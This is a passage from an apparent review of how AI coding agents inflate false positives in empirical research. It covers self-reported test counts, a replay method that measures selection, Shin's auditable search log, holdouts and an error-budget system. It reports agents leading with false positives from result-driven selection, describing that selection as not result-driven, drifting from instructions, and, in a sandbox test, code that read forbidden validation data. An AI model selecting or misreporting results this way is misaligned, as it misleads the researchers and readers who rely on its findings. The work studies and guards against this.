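Each of Miao and colleagues' runs took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so the whole comparison set cost about $100. The same amount could pay for a misleading paper. About 110 of the 4,392 approved analyses have a Z-statistic above 2.9 (p < 0.004). Someone who wanted to show that immigration increases support for welfare could publish any of these, and a reviewer would probably see a sound analysis with a strong result. If the other analyses were published with it, the reviewer would see that 71% of all estimates were negative.

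The computation is the same in both cases, and only what the reader sees differs. A useful disclosure would include the number of runs launched, every result, and how many runs were dropped and why. Bertran and colleagues would add the exact prompts, because an instruction to look for support can change the conclusion without causing an error in the code. Reports can also omit choices that are visible in the code. Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) call these "silent decisions" in *ForkSCOPE* and built a tool that extracts them by comparing each agent's program with its write-up.

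All of these disclosures depend on the operator including every run, because even complete logs from 60 runs can't show whether there was a 61st.

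## What coding agents say they tested, and how rerunning them reveals selection

A reader without complete logs could ask the agent how many tests it ran. Coding agents often volunteer this count and a correction based on it, but Gunsilius and colleagues found that these corrections give no reliable guarantee. They propose a method that needs no count. It reruns the agent on parts of the data and measures how much the choice of analysis depends on the results.

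### Four agents and a programme with no effect

The researchers simulated 100 randomised trials of an imaginary employment-support programme. Each trial had 2,000 participants across four sites and randomly assigned half of those at each site to the programme. The data covered nine outcomes, such as employment, debt and psychological distress, each measured after 6 and 12 months. The programme affected none of them, so every significant result was a false positive.

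Each agent received the data, a description of the trial and a request for "one compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the team's next study. The request encouraged the agent to explore the data and to discuss the alternatives it had considered and the exploratory nature of the result. The description set the general method, a regression comparing participants inside and outside the programme, but the agent chose the outcome, follow-up date, group of participants and control variables.

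The four agents ran on two models from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. The last four columns of the table cover only the reports that led with a significant finding.

| Model | Reports leading with p ≤ 0.05 | Median number of tests stated | Applied a correction | Corrected p-value in the opening | No concrete reason for doubt in the opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 90 | 58% | 7% | 85% |
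| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 312 | 100% | 25% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 342 | 100% | 7% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 378 | 96% | 10% | 35% |

These rates can arise without mistakes in the code. Nine outcomes at two dates already make 18 tests, and if the tests were independent, at least one would be significant by chance 60% of the time. Subgroups add many more tests. In a later version of the simulation, the researchers ran Luna's saved programs on new data that contained no effect. The programs gave false positives 4.1% to 5.9% of the time, about as often as valid tests should, so the problem was that the agent had picked them for their results.

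### The agents' own corrections

Three of the four agents corrected nearly all their significant findings but rarely mentioned the correction in the headline. The p-value an agent returned for its one compelling finding was always uncorrected, so a program that collected only those p-values would always miss the correction, though someone who read the whole report would usually find it. The table's correction columns understate how much the two Claude models disclosed, since most of their openings gave a reason to doubt the finding.

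The stated counts are also unstable. The researchers gave Sol real data from David Card and Alan Krueger's survey of 410 fast-food restaurants, conducted before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage in 1992. Sol reported a p-value of 0.027 and said it had tried 26 specifications, or versions of the regression. It then applied the Holm correction, which, like Bonferroni, multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, and got 26 × 0.027, or about 0.70.

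Gunsilius and colleagues checked how much the count of 26 depended on the particular run. They shuffled the state labels across the restaurants, which removed any real effect, and ran Sol 200 times with the same prompt. The counts Sol stated ranged from 12 to 1,252, with a median of 30. A p-value of 0.027 would become 0.32 if corrected for a count of 12, 0.65 for a count of 24, and 1 for a count of 38 or more.

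The extremes were rare, and the middle half of the counts fell between 24 and 36 tests. The agents reported these counts themselves, so the spread could reflect different amounts of searching, different ways of counting, or both. It isn't evidence that Sol misreported anything. But even a truthful count varies with the data and the model's randomness, so a correction based on it varies too.

### Why a truthful count can still fail

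The Bonferroni correction assumes that someone fixed the family of tests before seeing the data. If an agent counts its tests afterwards, the size of the family depends on the data.

Suppose an agent tests up to 20 independent outcomes in order, and none has a real effect. After each test, it compares the newest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests so far, and it stops at the first success. If it succeeds on the first test, it truthfully reports that it ran one test and needed no correction. If it succeeds on the fifth, it truthfully reports five tests and a threshold of 0.01. The correction always matches the reported count, but the agent finds a false positive about 17% of the time. This happens because the agent uses a lenient threshold for the early tests, even though it would have kept testing if they had failed. Dividing 0.05 by 20 for every test would keep the rate below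 5%.

Gelman's objection, that different data would have led to different tests, applies here too. When the researchers reran Sol on parts of the restaurant data, it chose an analysis outside its original 26 specifications in 25% to 36% of the runs. Across the reruns, it reported 129 distinct analyses. Correcting for the original 26 is enough to make the finding non-significant, but it doesn't guarantee a valid correction, because a valid family of tests must include every analysis the agent might report on any dataset. Correcting for 38 analyses raises the p-value from 0.027 to 1.

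An agent's own correction for multiple tests can also discard real effects. In 49 simulated trials where the programme did raise employment, Sol reported the same analysis each time. It corrected for 18 tests in 40 of the trials and applied no correction in the other nine. The effect was still significant in 30 of the 49. The researchers then compared each p-value with the p-values Sol got when it chose the same analysis on data with no effect. By that standard, 39 of the 49 were significant. Three uncorrected results counted as significant even though their p-values were in the same range as results that lost significance after correction, so the conclusion depended partly on whether Sol happened to apply a correction.

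### How the request affects the result

*Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* (Asher, Malzahn and colleagues, 2026) found much more restraint. The researchers ran 640 sessions in which Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, analysed data from four published papers with null results. When asked plainly, the agents produced estimates close to the published ones. Some other framings of the request led them to search across specifications and report larger effects.

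The two findings are compatible because the tasks differ. An agent estimating one named effect can use a standard method, but an agent looking for a compelling finding among nine outcomes has to choose among them, and an obvious way to choose is by the results.

A leading request can also change an agent's conclusion without changing its tests, and even a perfect count of the tests would not reveal this. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told agents to pick, among defensible approaches, the result closest to a hypothesis. The share of significantly negative estimates rose from 18.7% to 26.0% in Claude Code's runs and from 23.4% to 24.7% in Codex's, with overlapping confidence intervals. Claude Code's verdict on the hypothesis still flipped, while Codex's hardly changed.

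Newer models may respond less to some framings. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment by Miao and colleagues, in which agents with opposing personas reached opposing results. They reproduced the gap with the original model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Luna, no agent reported a significant result in its persona's direction. But Luna also reported a significant finding in 97 of 99 trials of a useless programme, so resistance to a persona is weak evidence about selection in general.

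### How the replay method works

The replay method relies on an operator being able to reset a coding agent and run it again on different data, and on the agent's analysis being a program that anyone can execute. The method starts from a finished run, in which the agent chose an analysis (a statistical model and a null hypothesis) and reported a p-value, u.

1. Draw many random subsamples of the data, each much smaller than the original. In the simulations they held a tenth of the participants.
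2. Execute the agent's saved program on every subsample, without any change, to get a p-value for the original analysis.
3. Sort the subsamples into a favourable group, where that p-value is at or below u, and an unfavourable group, where it is above u.
4. Rerun the agent from the beginning on subsamples from each group, with the original prompt and no knowledge of the first run. Once the agent has committed to an analysis, show it a description of the original one and ask whether the two have the same model and null hypothesis.
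5. Compare how often the agent chose the original analysis in the favourable group (a1) and in the unfavourable group (a0).

The corrected p-value is then:

corrected p = u·a1 / (u·a1 + (1 − u)·a0)

For example, suppose u is 0.03, a1 is 0.60 and a0 is 0.25, and the null hypothesis is true for 1,000 datasets. A valid p-value is at or below 0.03 in 30 of them, and the agent reports the analysis in 60% of those, or 18. It also reports the analysis in 25% of the other 970, or about 242. The agent therefore reports the analysis about 260 times, and the p-value is at or below 0.03 in 18 of those reports, or 6.9%. The corrected p-value is 0.069, so the result is no longer significant at the 0.05 level.

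The selection multiplier, here 2.3, is the corrected p-value divided by the reported one. It measures how much more likely the agent is to choose an analysis when the result looks good than it is overall. If a1 equals a0, the multiplier is 1 and the reported p-value needs no correction, however many other tests the agent ran. If the agent never chooses the analysis on unfavourable data, the corrected p-value is 1.

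Replay differs from a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies a p-value by the number of tests. Multiplying this way is roughly right for an agent that always reports the smallest p-value. An agent that looks at 30 results but reports the standard analysis regardless has selected very little, and replay barely changes its p-value. If an agent reports one unusual analysis only when it is significant, the multiplier needed for that analysis can exceed the number of tests in the family, so Bonferroni would correct too little. Replay also differs from the agentic bootstrap, which keeps the data and varies the prompt.

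The subsamples have to look like real datasets. Many resampling methods draw rows with replacement, which creates duplicates that an agent might notice. In early trials, agents saw that the sample sizes in the documentation didn't match the data and spent part of their analysis trying to reconcile them, so the researchers adjusted the documentation for each subsample.

### Error rates after correction

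A limited number of reruns gives only a rough estimate of a1 and a0. Gunsilius and colleagues therefore call a result significant only if the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence band for the corrected p-value is below 0.05.

They first tried the method on a simple program that picked the smallest of six p-values 80% of the time and a random one otherwise. Without a correction, the program would produce a false positive about 22% of the time. With 100 reruns per group, the method's false positive rate was 4.2%, and its decision matched that of the exact correction in 98% of the datasets.

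They then applied it to Luna, on the simulated trials and on data from three published economics papers. For two of the papers, one on a workplace wellness programme and one on a financial information video for mothers, they shuffled the records of which participants had received the treatment. For the third, which used a consumer survey, they invented a treatment that nobody had received.

| Data with no effect | Datasets | Significant by Luna's own p-value | Significant after replay |
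|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated employment programme | 99 | 98.0% | 5.1% |
| Workplace wellness | 34 | 100% | 8.8% |
| Financial information for mothers | 34 | 97.1% | 0% |
| Consumer survey | 34 | 94.1% | 8.8% |
| Three published datasets combined | 102 | 97.1% | 5.9% |

That is a very large improvement, but five false positives in 99 datasets and six in 102 are each compatible with a true error rate from about 2% to 12%. These tests also used only Luna, so they don't establish the corrected rate for the other three models.

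Luna selected strongly for favourable results, choosing its original analysis again on 10.1% of the favourable subsamples of the simulated trials but only 0.31% of the unfavourable ones. The median multiplier was 19, so a typical finding would have needed a reported p-value below about 0.0026 to remain significant after correction. In 19 of the 99 trials, Luna never chose the original analysis again, so the method set the corrected p-value to 1. This default helps limit false positives but also hides some real effects.

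The replay test detected real effects on employment less often than a test chosen in advance. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, the test chosen in advance detected the effect in 79% of trials and the replay test in 49%. With an effect of 9.6 points, the figures were 99% and 88%. Luna's own p-value was significant in every trial at both effect sizes, but it was also significant in 98% of the trials with no effect, so a significant result from Luna was almost no evidence of a real effect.

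The researchers also checked replay against selection rules they knew exactly, by having Luna choose among 108 regressions on the immigration data. Under one rule, Luna had to report a named regression if its result was significant in the desired direction and switch to another otherwise. It chose the named regression on 198 of 200 favourable subsamples and 9 of 200 unfavourable ones. Replay raised the p-value from 0.026 to 0.366, close to the exact answer of 0.350. When Luna had to report the named regression whatever the result, the p-value stayed at 0.026.

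### Immigration and the minimum wage

The first application used survey answers from 154,921 people in 46 countries. Writing as someone at a pro-immigration think tank, the researchers asked Luna for the most compelling finding about immigration and support for welfare. Luna tested six outcomes and chose support for government help for the unemployed because "it has the clearest negative estimate". An immigrant share 10 percentage points higher was associated with 4.6 points less support on a 100-point scale (p = 0.0123).

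Luna described the extra regressions in its log as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision", but the reruns indicate that its results influenced which analysis it chose. Luna chose the same analysis on 79 of 500 favourable subsamples and 32 of 500 unfavourable ones, a multiplier of 2.42. The result was still significant after correcting for this selection, with a p-value of 0.030 and a confidence band whose upper end was below 0.05.

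In the second application, the agents looked for the most statistically compelling effect of New Jersey's minimum wage increase in the Card and Krueger data. Luna found that the increase added about three employees per restaurant, with a p-value of 0.025. It chose that analysis in 12.6% of favourable reruns and 7.2% of unfavourable ones. The corrected p-value was 0.043, but its confidence band reached 0.052, so the result was no longer significant. For Sol, replay raised the p-value from 0.027 to 0.053, whereas Sol's own correction had raised it to 0.70.

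Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same analysis in about 90% of reruns in both groups, so its multiplier was 1.00 and its p-value stayed at 0.041. On the full data, it declined to lead with the most compelling result, since "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence". A Bonferroni correction for 30 tests would have raised the p-value to 1.

Sonnet mentioned the original study in 18.7% of its sessions, so it might have memorized the accepted analysis. That explanation is unlikely, because the multiplier was 1.01 when the researchers disguised the data. But Sonnet also led with a false positive in 74% of the simulated trials. Low selection on one task doesn't imply low selection on another, so an operator would have to measure it for each task.

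### Cost and assumptions

Replay needs hundreds or thousands of agent runs for each p-value. The larger simulation used 640 reruns per finding, the immigration analysis 1,000 and Luna's minimum-wage analysis 3,000. At the $1.68 per run that Miao and colleagues paid for a different agent, these reruns would cost about $1,100, $1,700 and $5,000. In some experiments, the agent took up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as the saved program took to run, so the method sorts the subsamples before it reruns the agent.

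The mathematical guarantee holds for large samples and depends on several assumptions. The most demanding, stable selection, is that the agent's preference for favourable results is about as strong on a subsample as on the full data. This can fail when a moderate effect influences the agent's choice with 2,000 participants but is undetectable with 200. More reruns would not help, because they would only measure the wrong multiplier more precisely. The agent must also choose the original analysis reasonably often. A request to "find me something interesting" could produce a different analysis nearly every time, leaving too few matches to compare.

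Another assumption is that the agent truthfully reports what it analysed and correctly judges whether two analyses match. For the minimum-wage data, the researchers had Sol check Luna's judgements. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) suggests caution when the prompt is leading. Some of its tasks were impossible because the data or code was missing, and the correct response was to report that. When the prompt pushed for confirming results, Claude Code's accuracy on these tasks fell from 100% to 70%, and Codex's from 90% to 60%.

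The data must also consist of independent units that the method can sample. In the immigration study, the units were whole countries, because people in one country share the same immigration level. The method does not apply to time series or spatial data, because neighbouring observations depend on one another.

### Replaying a search that spans several sessions

Gunsilius and colleagues also assume that nobody used the data to choose the prompt. Apart from the data, they count everything the agent can read at the start as part of the prompt, including notes kept from earlier runs, and their method holds all of it fixed. A note about coding style doesn't violate the assumption, but a note about what an earlier session found in the same data does.

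In the two-session example, the first session compares 20 regions and leaves a note that region 14 looks most promising. Suppose the second session tests region 14 and gets a p-value of 0.03. An operator who replays only the second session, with the note in place, would see the agent test region 14 on nearly every subsample, favourable or not. Both a1 and a0 would be close to 1, and the corrected p-value would still be 0.03. The method would detect no selection because all of it happened in the first session.

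The operator would have to replay the whole chain from the start. This is an inference from the method's assumptions, which Gunsilius and colleagues did not test. In each rerun, the first session would start with no note, see only the subsample, and write its own note, perhaps about region 6. The second session would then read that note and work on the same subsample.

If the 20 regions are independent and the new price has no effect, region 14 would have the smallest p-value in about 76% of the favourable subsamples and 2.8% of the unfavourable ones. The formula then adjusts the p-value from 0.03 to 0.46, which equals 1 − 0.97^20, the probability that the smallest of 20 p-values is at or below 0.03. Replaying the chain would therefore give the full correction for searching 20 regions without anyone having to count the tests.

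Rerunning the parent agent also reruns any subagents it starts, so nobody has to merge their logs. If a script restarts disappointing runs, the operator can replay it along with the agent. But the operator can't rerun a person's decision to try again after seeing a result, and Gunsilius and colleagues leave such decisions out of their method.

Replaying a chain would also take a lot of computation. Rerunning a ten-session chain 640 times to get one p-value would take 6,400 sessions, and probably more, because a longer chain has more points at which a rerun can drift towards a different analysis. The operator would need to know how each session started and what passed from one to the next, so a deleted note or a forgotten first session would make the replay impossible.

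## A search log that survives restarts: an experiment in economic forecasting

A single log that every session reads and extends is a safeguard that takes less work than replaying a whole chain of sessions. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Shin, 2026) describes such a log and tries it on a forecasting problem. Minchul Shin of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia released the paper in March 2026 and revised it in June and August.

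### Four files and a loop

Shin adapted the design from autoresearch, Andrej Karpathy's open-source project in which a coding agent repeatedly edits a program to improve its score. The agent works in a folder with four files:

- The instructions set out the goal and the rules in about 835 words.
- The editable script contains the forecasting method, and it is the only code the agent may change.
- The fixed evaluator runs the script on the search data and returns a score.
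- The log has a row for every attempt, with the score, a one-line description and a label: keep, discard or crash.

In each round, the agent edits the script, saves the new version, runs the evaluator and adds a row to the log. If the score improved, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it restores the previous version and tries something else.

The agent adds the row before it decides whether to keep the change, so an interruption at that point can't erase the record of a failed attempt. The log also stays outside the version history, because the command that undoes a failed script would otherwise remove its row too.

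### How the count survives a restart

A search of 200 experiments can outgrow the model's context window. Whenever a session filled the window, a small program outside the agent started a new one. The new session read the log and the version history, found the best score so far and continued from there. Its prompt also included the number of experiments remaining, for example 60 if the log had 140 rows and the limit was 200.

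If a session stopped after saving a script but before logging it, the next session ran that script and added the missing row. The instructions required a fixed random seed in any script that used randomness, so rerunning one would not count as a new test.

The outer program also counted the rows itself and refused to launch another session once the count reached the limit, a check that works even if the agent ignores the log. Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, also used a log as an agent's memory across sessions, but partway through they had to change their instructions to make the agent read the whole log at the start of each session.

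The outer program checks Shin's limit only between sessions, so a session in progress can exceed it. With a limit of about 200, the three searches ran 232, 228 and 201 experiments. The overshoot does little harm to the count, because the log includes the extra experiments. The limit caps the number of experiments but, unlike an error budget, sets no threshold for any of them. Each search runs one experiment at a time, which avoids parallel agents writing to the same ledger at once.

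Unlike the note about region 14 in the earlier example, Shin's log gives each new session the best result together with every recorded failure.

### Three searches for a better growth forecast

The task was to combine 23 professional forecasts of euro-area economic growth into one. A simple average is hard to beat, because estimating better weights from a short history introduces errors. In 2019, Shin and Francis Diebold proposed peLASSO, a method that drops some forecasters and pulls the weights of the others towards equality. They found the best values for its two settings only with hindsight. Shin asked Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, for a rule that would choose the settings from the data available at the time of each forecast.

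The score was the root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared forecast error) over 65 quarters ending in 2016. After the searches finished, Shin added the 36 quarters from 2017 to 2025 as a holdout, meaning data used only to check the results. The table shows each error divided by the simple average's error, so a figure below 1 is an improvement.

| Method | Experiments | Search data | Holdout | Holdout without 2020 | p-value, full holdout |
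|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search 1 | 232 | 0.858 | 0.945 | 0.861 | 0.177 |
| Search 2 | 228 | 0.510 | 0.811 | 0.739 | 0.127 |
| Search 3 | 201 | 0.808 | 1.089 | 1.165 | 0.852 |
| peLASSO with hindsight | – | 0.930 | 0.995 | 0.960 | 0.191 |

The methods from all three searches beat the simple average on the search data, but their advantage shrank or disappeared on the holdout. Search 2's method cut the error by 49% on the search data and by 19% on the holdout. Search 3's method had the second-best score on the search data but did worse than the simple average on the holdout. The methods from searches 1 and 2 also beat the two best averaging rules from the 2019 study, which both scored 0.974 on the holdout.

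The p-values come from the Diebold–Mariano test, which compares two methods' errors period by period. None is below 0.05. Even with 2020 excluded, when search 2's method had a 26% lower error than the simple average, the p-value was 0.108. Shin treats these tests as descriptive because they have little power, with only 36 quarters of data and correlated errors in nearby quarters. *ForeComp* (Shin and Schor, 2026) describes software for such tests that can plot the tradeoff between false positives and missed effects.

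The pandemic makes the holdout even less informative. The four quarters of 2020 account for about 87% of the simple average's total squared error, so the full-holdout column mostly measures how each method handled that year.

Shin also rebuilt the dataset from current sources, which changed the growth figures for the original period by an average of 0.08 percentage points. The holdout results for searches 1 and 2 barely changed, but search 3's fell from 1.089 to 0.962, so we can't tell from the holdout whether search 3's method is better or worse than a simple average.

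### Drift away from the instructions

Shin had told the agent to focus on peLASSO and "not try to combine with other methods". But the instructions also suggested combining earlier near-misses or trying more radical approaches if the agent ran out of ideas. In the logs, all three searches began by tuning peLASSO and moved away from it as improvements became harder to find.

Search 1 ended with a scheme that weights forecasters by their accuracy over the last two quarters, using a 14th power that the agent chose after trying powers from 2 to 20. Search 2 replaced peLASSO with a method that ranks forecasters by recent accuracy, takes the median forecast of the best ones and adjusts it by 80% of the latest error. Without that adjustment, the method's relative error on the holdout rises from 0.811 to 0.990, so nearly all of its advantage came from a step that Shin had not asked for. Search 3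 stayed closest to peLASSO and did worst on the holdout, though three searches are too few to show a pattern.

A program can check which file the agent edited and how long a script ran, but not whether the script still counts as peLASSO. This matters for multiplicity because a family of tests limited to ways to tune peLASSO would leave out the method that search 2 reported.

### What the row count leaves out

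Each search had its own log and its own budget, so the outer program would have allowed more searches. If Shin had published only search 2, readers would have seen a complete log of 228 experiments and no sign of the other 433. Shin reported all three searches, so readers can count all 661 experiments. The count for the dataset should also include the human analyses in the 2019 study, which used the same 65 quarters and gave the agent its starting point.

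Separate budgets also make sense only if no search uses another's results. Shin started each search with a fresh agent and the same simple average, and the instructions gave each search its own branch of the version history, but an agent can still read other branches. Askarbekuly and colleagues found that one of their agents had read another run's unfinished solution this way, and they switched to a fresh copy of the project for every run. If search 3 built on search 1's results, its own 201 rows would undercount the tests behind its method. There is no sign that this happened in Shin's experiment, where the searches ended with quite different methods.

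A row may also stand for more than one test. *Conformal Kelly* (Ryan, 2026) reports a similar agent search for an investment strategy over three sessions. Its log has 47 rows, but the agent scored about 200 configurations because it often tried a range of settings within one experiment. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent logged about 100 hypotheses and submitted about 150 computing jobs. Some jobs failed at launch, so the difference of about 50 is not a count of hidden tests, but it shows that the number of rows can differ from the number of runs.

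In Shin's design, the agent writes the rows, so the count is right only if the agent logs every score it sees. If the evaluator wrote each row automatically, the count would depend much less on the agent. Readers can't fully check the rows, because the public archive contains the logs and the final scripts but not the complete version history.

Even a perfect count of the tests would not by itself correct for them. Shin says the protocol disciplines the search but does not replace formal inference after selection. The agent here minimised forecast errors, but the same loop could minimise a p-value, which Shin says would amount to automated p-hacking. Dividing 0.05 by 661 gives a threshold of about 0.000076, but this may be too lenient, because different data would have led to different scripts. The replay method of Gunsilius and colleagues can't correct for this because it doesn't apply to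 time series.

### What a holdout can and cannot replace

If a researcher scores one finished script once, on holdout data that played no part in the search, a valid test can use the ordinary 0.05 threshold. This holds whether the search took 228 attempts or 10,000, and whether or not anyone logged them, because the agent couldn't tune the script to chance patterns in data it never saw. The holdout also accounts for the analyses the agent would have tried if the data had been different, which no log can list. For the final result, it can replace both counting the attempts and correcting for them, but detecting drift still requires the log.

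This protection makes real effects easier to miss. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, gave agents 700 months of simulated investment returns and withheld another 360. When nothing predicted the returns, the agents still reported a successful forecast in 16% to 44% of datasets. A fixed test on the withheld months reduced false positives to 5% or less. But when a real predictor explained 1% of the variation in returns, that test detected it in only 25% to 28% of the datasets that three commercial agents had analysed. A conventional test on the 700 months, corrected for nine comparisons, detected it in 56%, although its false positive rate was 8%.

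Liu also told the three commercial agents to report success only if the result was significant at the 5% level after accounting for everything they had tried. False positive rates fell to between 0% and 3%. Claude Opus 5.5 still detected the real predictor in 45% of datasets, more than it did with the holdout, but the two OpenAI models detected it in only 6% and 15%. An advantage of a holdout test is that its error rate doesn't depend on how each agent interprets the instruction.

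The holdout must also be new to the model. Shin's agent had no files for 2017 to 2025, but Claude may have learned about those years in training. This is a realistic concern, since Liu found that Opus 5.5 could recall some historical investment returns from memory. An agent with internet access could also have downloaded the data. Shin therefore calls the holdout a guardrail rather than proof, and suggests cutting off internet access during a search.

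Tests on a holdout also need their own count. Shin's rule allows one evaluation per search, so three searches mean three tests on the same 36 quarters. A Bonferroni correction for three tests would lower the threshold to about 0.017, which is still far more lenient than correcting for 661.

The appendix scores nine agent-written methods, including intermediate versions, with and without 2020 and on both versions of the dataset. That makes 36 p-values, the smallest of which is 0.054. Shin reports them all and claims significance for none, but someone who published only the smallest could present it as the result of a single holdout test.

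Ryan guarded against this kind of selection by registering two final configurations, nine comparison portfolios and the criteria for success before opening the holdout, which was opened only once. The main configuration's annual growth fell from 28.5% on the search data to 8.5% on the holdout, below the 9.5% from holding equal amounts of each fund. However, the registration is in a private repository, so readers can't confirm that it was made before the holdout was opened.

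Other projects restrict what happens after a failure. *SoL-Pi* (2026), where agents search for ways to make agent software more efficient, discards any candidate that fails on the held-out benchmark and never returns its result to the search. This stops agents from tuning a candidate to the benchmark, but each new candidate evaluated on it is still another test.

Shin's holdout is now public too. Anyone who starts a new search knowing that search 2's method did well from 2017 to 2025 has already used those years to choose a direction. The euro area produces four growth figures a year, so a new holdout of the same length would take nine years to collect.

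## An error budget built into the program, and what a second run does to it

Shin's shared log counts experiments but doesn't set a significance threshold for any of them. Sargsyan's research system uses a program that calculates each threshold from an error budget and cannot run a test without updating that budget. This keeps false discoveries well below the target within one campaign, meaning a bounded series of tests. But if someone launches the program again, the new campaign starts with a full budget.

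### Spending and refilling an error budget

The Bonferroni correction requires the number of tests in advance, which nobody knows when an agent searches freely. With alpha spending, the analyst instead fixes an endless list of thresholds that add up to at most 0.05, such as 0.025, 0.0125 and so on, halving each time. The union bound then keeps the FWER at or below 5% however many tests follow. To find the next threshold, the analyst only needs to know how many tests came before it. But the thresholds shrink fast, and the tenth on this list is about 0.00005. The budget that Benhamou and colleagues set for trading rules is a form of alpha spending, since a dropped rule's share is never returned to the budget.

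Foster and Stine (2008), in *Alpha-Investing*, made the budget refillable. Each test draws on it, but each rejected null hypothesis adds to it, so a productive search can keep going. Ramdas, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory*, explain why this can still control the false discovery rate. On average, tests of true null hypotheses produce no more false positives than the sum of their thresholds. If a search's thresholds add up to 1 and it has made 20 discoveries, at most about one of the 20 should be false, which is 5%. Each further discovery lets the sum of thresholds rise by 0.05 without pushing that rate above 5%.

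Because of the refund, the method no longer controls the FWER. Foster and Stine's guarantee is also slightly weaker than FDR control, because it limits the expected number of false discoveries divided by the expected number of discoveries, whereas the FDR is the expected value of the ratio itself. *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (Javanmard and Montanari, 2017) proves FDR control for a large class of these methods, provided that the p-values of true null hypotheses are independent of one another and of all the other p-values.

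Sargsyan's system uses one method from that class, called LORD (levels based on recent discovery). The threshold for test number t is:

α_t = γ_t · W₀ + (α − W₀) · (γ_(t−τ₁) + γ_(t−τ₂) + …)

Here α is the target FDR, W₀ is the starting budget, and τ₁, τ₂, … are the positions in the sequence of the earlier tests that led to discoveries. The γ values are an infinite series of weights that decline and sum to 1. Sargsyan uses γ_j = 0.0772 · log(max(j, 2)) / (j · e^√(log j)), so the first three weights are 0.0535, 0.0116 and 0.0099. The first term spends the starting budget gradually. The second spends the refund of α − W₀ from each discovery, with the largest share going to the next test.

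Sargsyan illustrates the formula with an agent trying to improve a program that classifies wines. The example uses five invented p-values, a target of 0.05 and a starting budget of 0.005. The last column, calculated from the formula, gives what the threshold would have been if no earlier test had led to a discovery.

| Test | Proposed improvement | p-value | Threshold | Discovery? | Threshold without earlier discoveries |
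|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New kernel (the function that compares two wines) | 0.00009 | 0.00027 | Yes | 0.00027 |
| 2 | Rescaling the measurements | 0.04784 | 0.00247 | No | 0.00006 |
| 3 | Tuning the penalty for complexity | 0.00001 | 0.00057 | Yes | 0.00005 |
| 4 | Polynomial kernel | 0.32467 | 0.00290 | No | 0.00004 |
| 5 | Dropping some measurements | 0.13846 | 0.00093 | No | 0.00003 |

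The first discovery adds 0.045 × 0.0535, or about 0.0024, to the second threshold. Rescaling still fails, although its p-value of 0.048 is below the usual threshold of 0.05. By test 5, two discoveries have raised the agent's threshold to about 27 times what it would have been without them.

### A program that can't skip the accounting

In Sargsyan's system, a language model proposes improvements to a machine-learning model and writes the code for them. A separate program, written in Haskell, decides whether each improvement is significant. Its only function for testing a hypothesis runs the experiment, receives the p-value, compares it with the LORD threshold and updates the budget. Haskell checks a program's structure before running it and rejects any code that would test a hypothesis without updating the budget. The function also checks that the test counter has gone up by exactly one and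 halts the campaign if it hasn't.

The system also controls how the p-values are computed. Before the model writes any code, the Haskell program generates a harness, a fixed script that loads the data and performs the statistical test. The model's code receives only exploration data. The harness compares the new version with the baseline on validation rows that it reserves for that one hypothesis, using a permutation test. If the two versions are equally good, swapping their errors on any row makes no difference, so the harness swaps them at random many times and counts how often the resulting gap is at least as large as the real one.

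The FDR guarantee depends on four conditions:

| Condition | What it requires | How the system meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Valid p-values | A test gives false positives no more often than its threshold allows | The harness's permutation test, checked by experiment |
| Predictable thresholds | Each threshold depends only on earlier results | The structure of the Haskell program |
| Independence | The p-value of a true null hypothesis does not depend on earlier decisions | Separate validation rows for each hypothesis |
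| Budget | The thresholds add up to at most α times the number of discoveries, or α if there are none | A computer-checked proof |

Sargsyan proved the budget condition in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, along with control of the ratio that Foster and Stine used. The Lean proof of full FDR control covers only thresholds that don't depend on earlier discoveries, so for LORD, whose thresholds do, the system relies on Javanmard and Montanari's conventional proof. Further proofs show that for up to 10,000 tests, rounding errors can't push a threshold above the remaining budget if the settings leave a small margin. Sargsyan's settings leave at least eight times the margin needed. Without the margin, one example overspent the budget by about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷.

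A harness that gives the model only the exploration data can't stop the model's code from opening other files, so Sargsyan also built a sandbox in which the validation file doesn't exist. Sargsyan tested it with programs that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote under a prompt that rewarded only validation accuracy and told it to load any validation data it could find. All of the working programs read the validation file when run without the sandbox, and none could read it inside the sandbox. No program written under an ordinary prompt tried to open the file. The main system doesn't use the sandbox yet, and no sandbox can hide a public dataset that the model can obtain elsewhere.

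### A large drop in false discoveries, and a case where the budget didn't help

Sargsyan simulated campaigns of 2,000 hypotheses, 10% of them real effects, and averaged the results over 100 runs. The FDR was 41% with a fixed threshold of 0.05 and 1.1% with LORD, against a target of 5%. Power, the share of real effects that the tests detected, fell from 64% to 29%. A typical campaign would therefore produce roughly 90 false discoveries and 128 true ones with the fixed threshold, and fewer than one false discovery and 58 true ones with LORD.

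The simulation generated valid p-values, so it tested only the accounting. In a case study on real wine data, an earlier version of the harness produced invalid p-values. It split the data into training and test portions 30 times and treated the 30 results as independent, although the portions overlapped. Three of five proposed improvements got p-values between 0.00004 and 0.00009, low enough to pass LORD's thresholds. With the permutation test on separate rows, the same three had p-values of 0.250, 1.000 and 0.125, and none of the five was significant.

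The budget was correct both times. In a separate check with no real difference between the models, the old test gave false positives 37% of the time at a threshold of 0.05, compared with 4.9% for the permutation test. No threshold formula can correct for a test that overstates the evidence this much.

According to Sargsyan, rescaling the measurements does help on the wine data, but the valid test missed this because it had so few rows per hypothesis. On a simulated dataset with about 720 validation rows per hypothesis, the same system found all three real improvements and dismissed two useless changes.

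### What a restart does to the threshold

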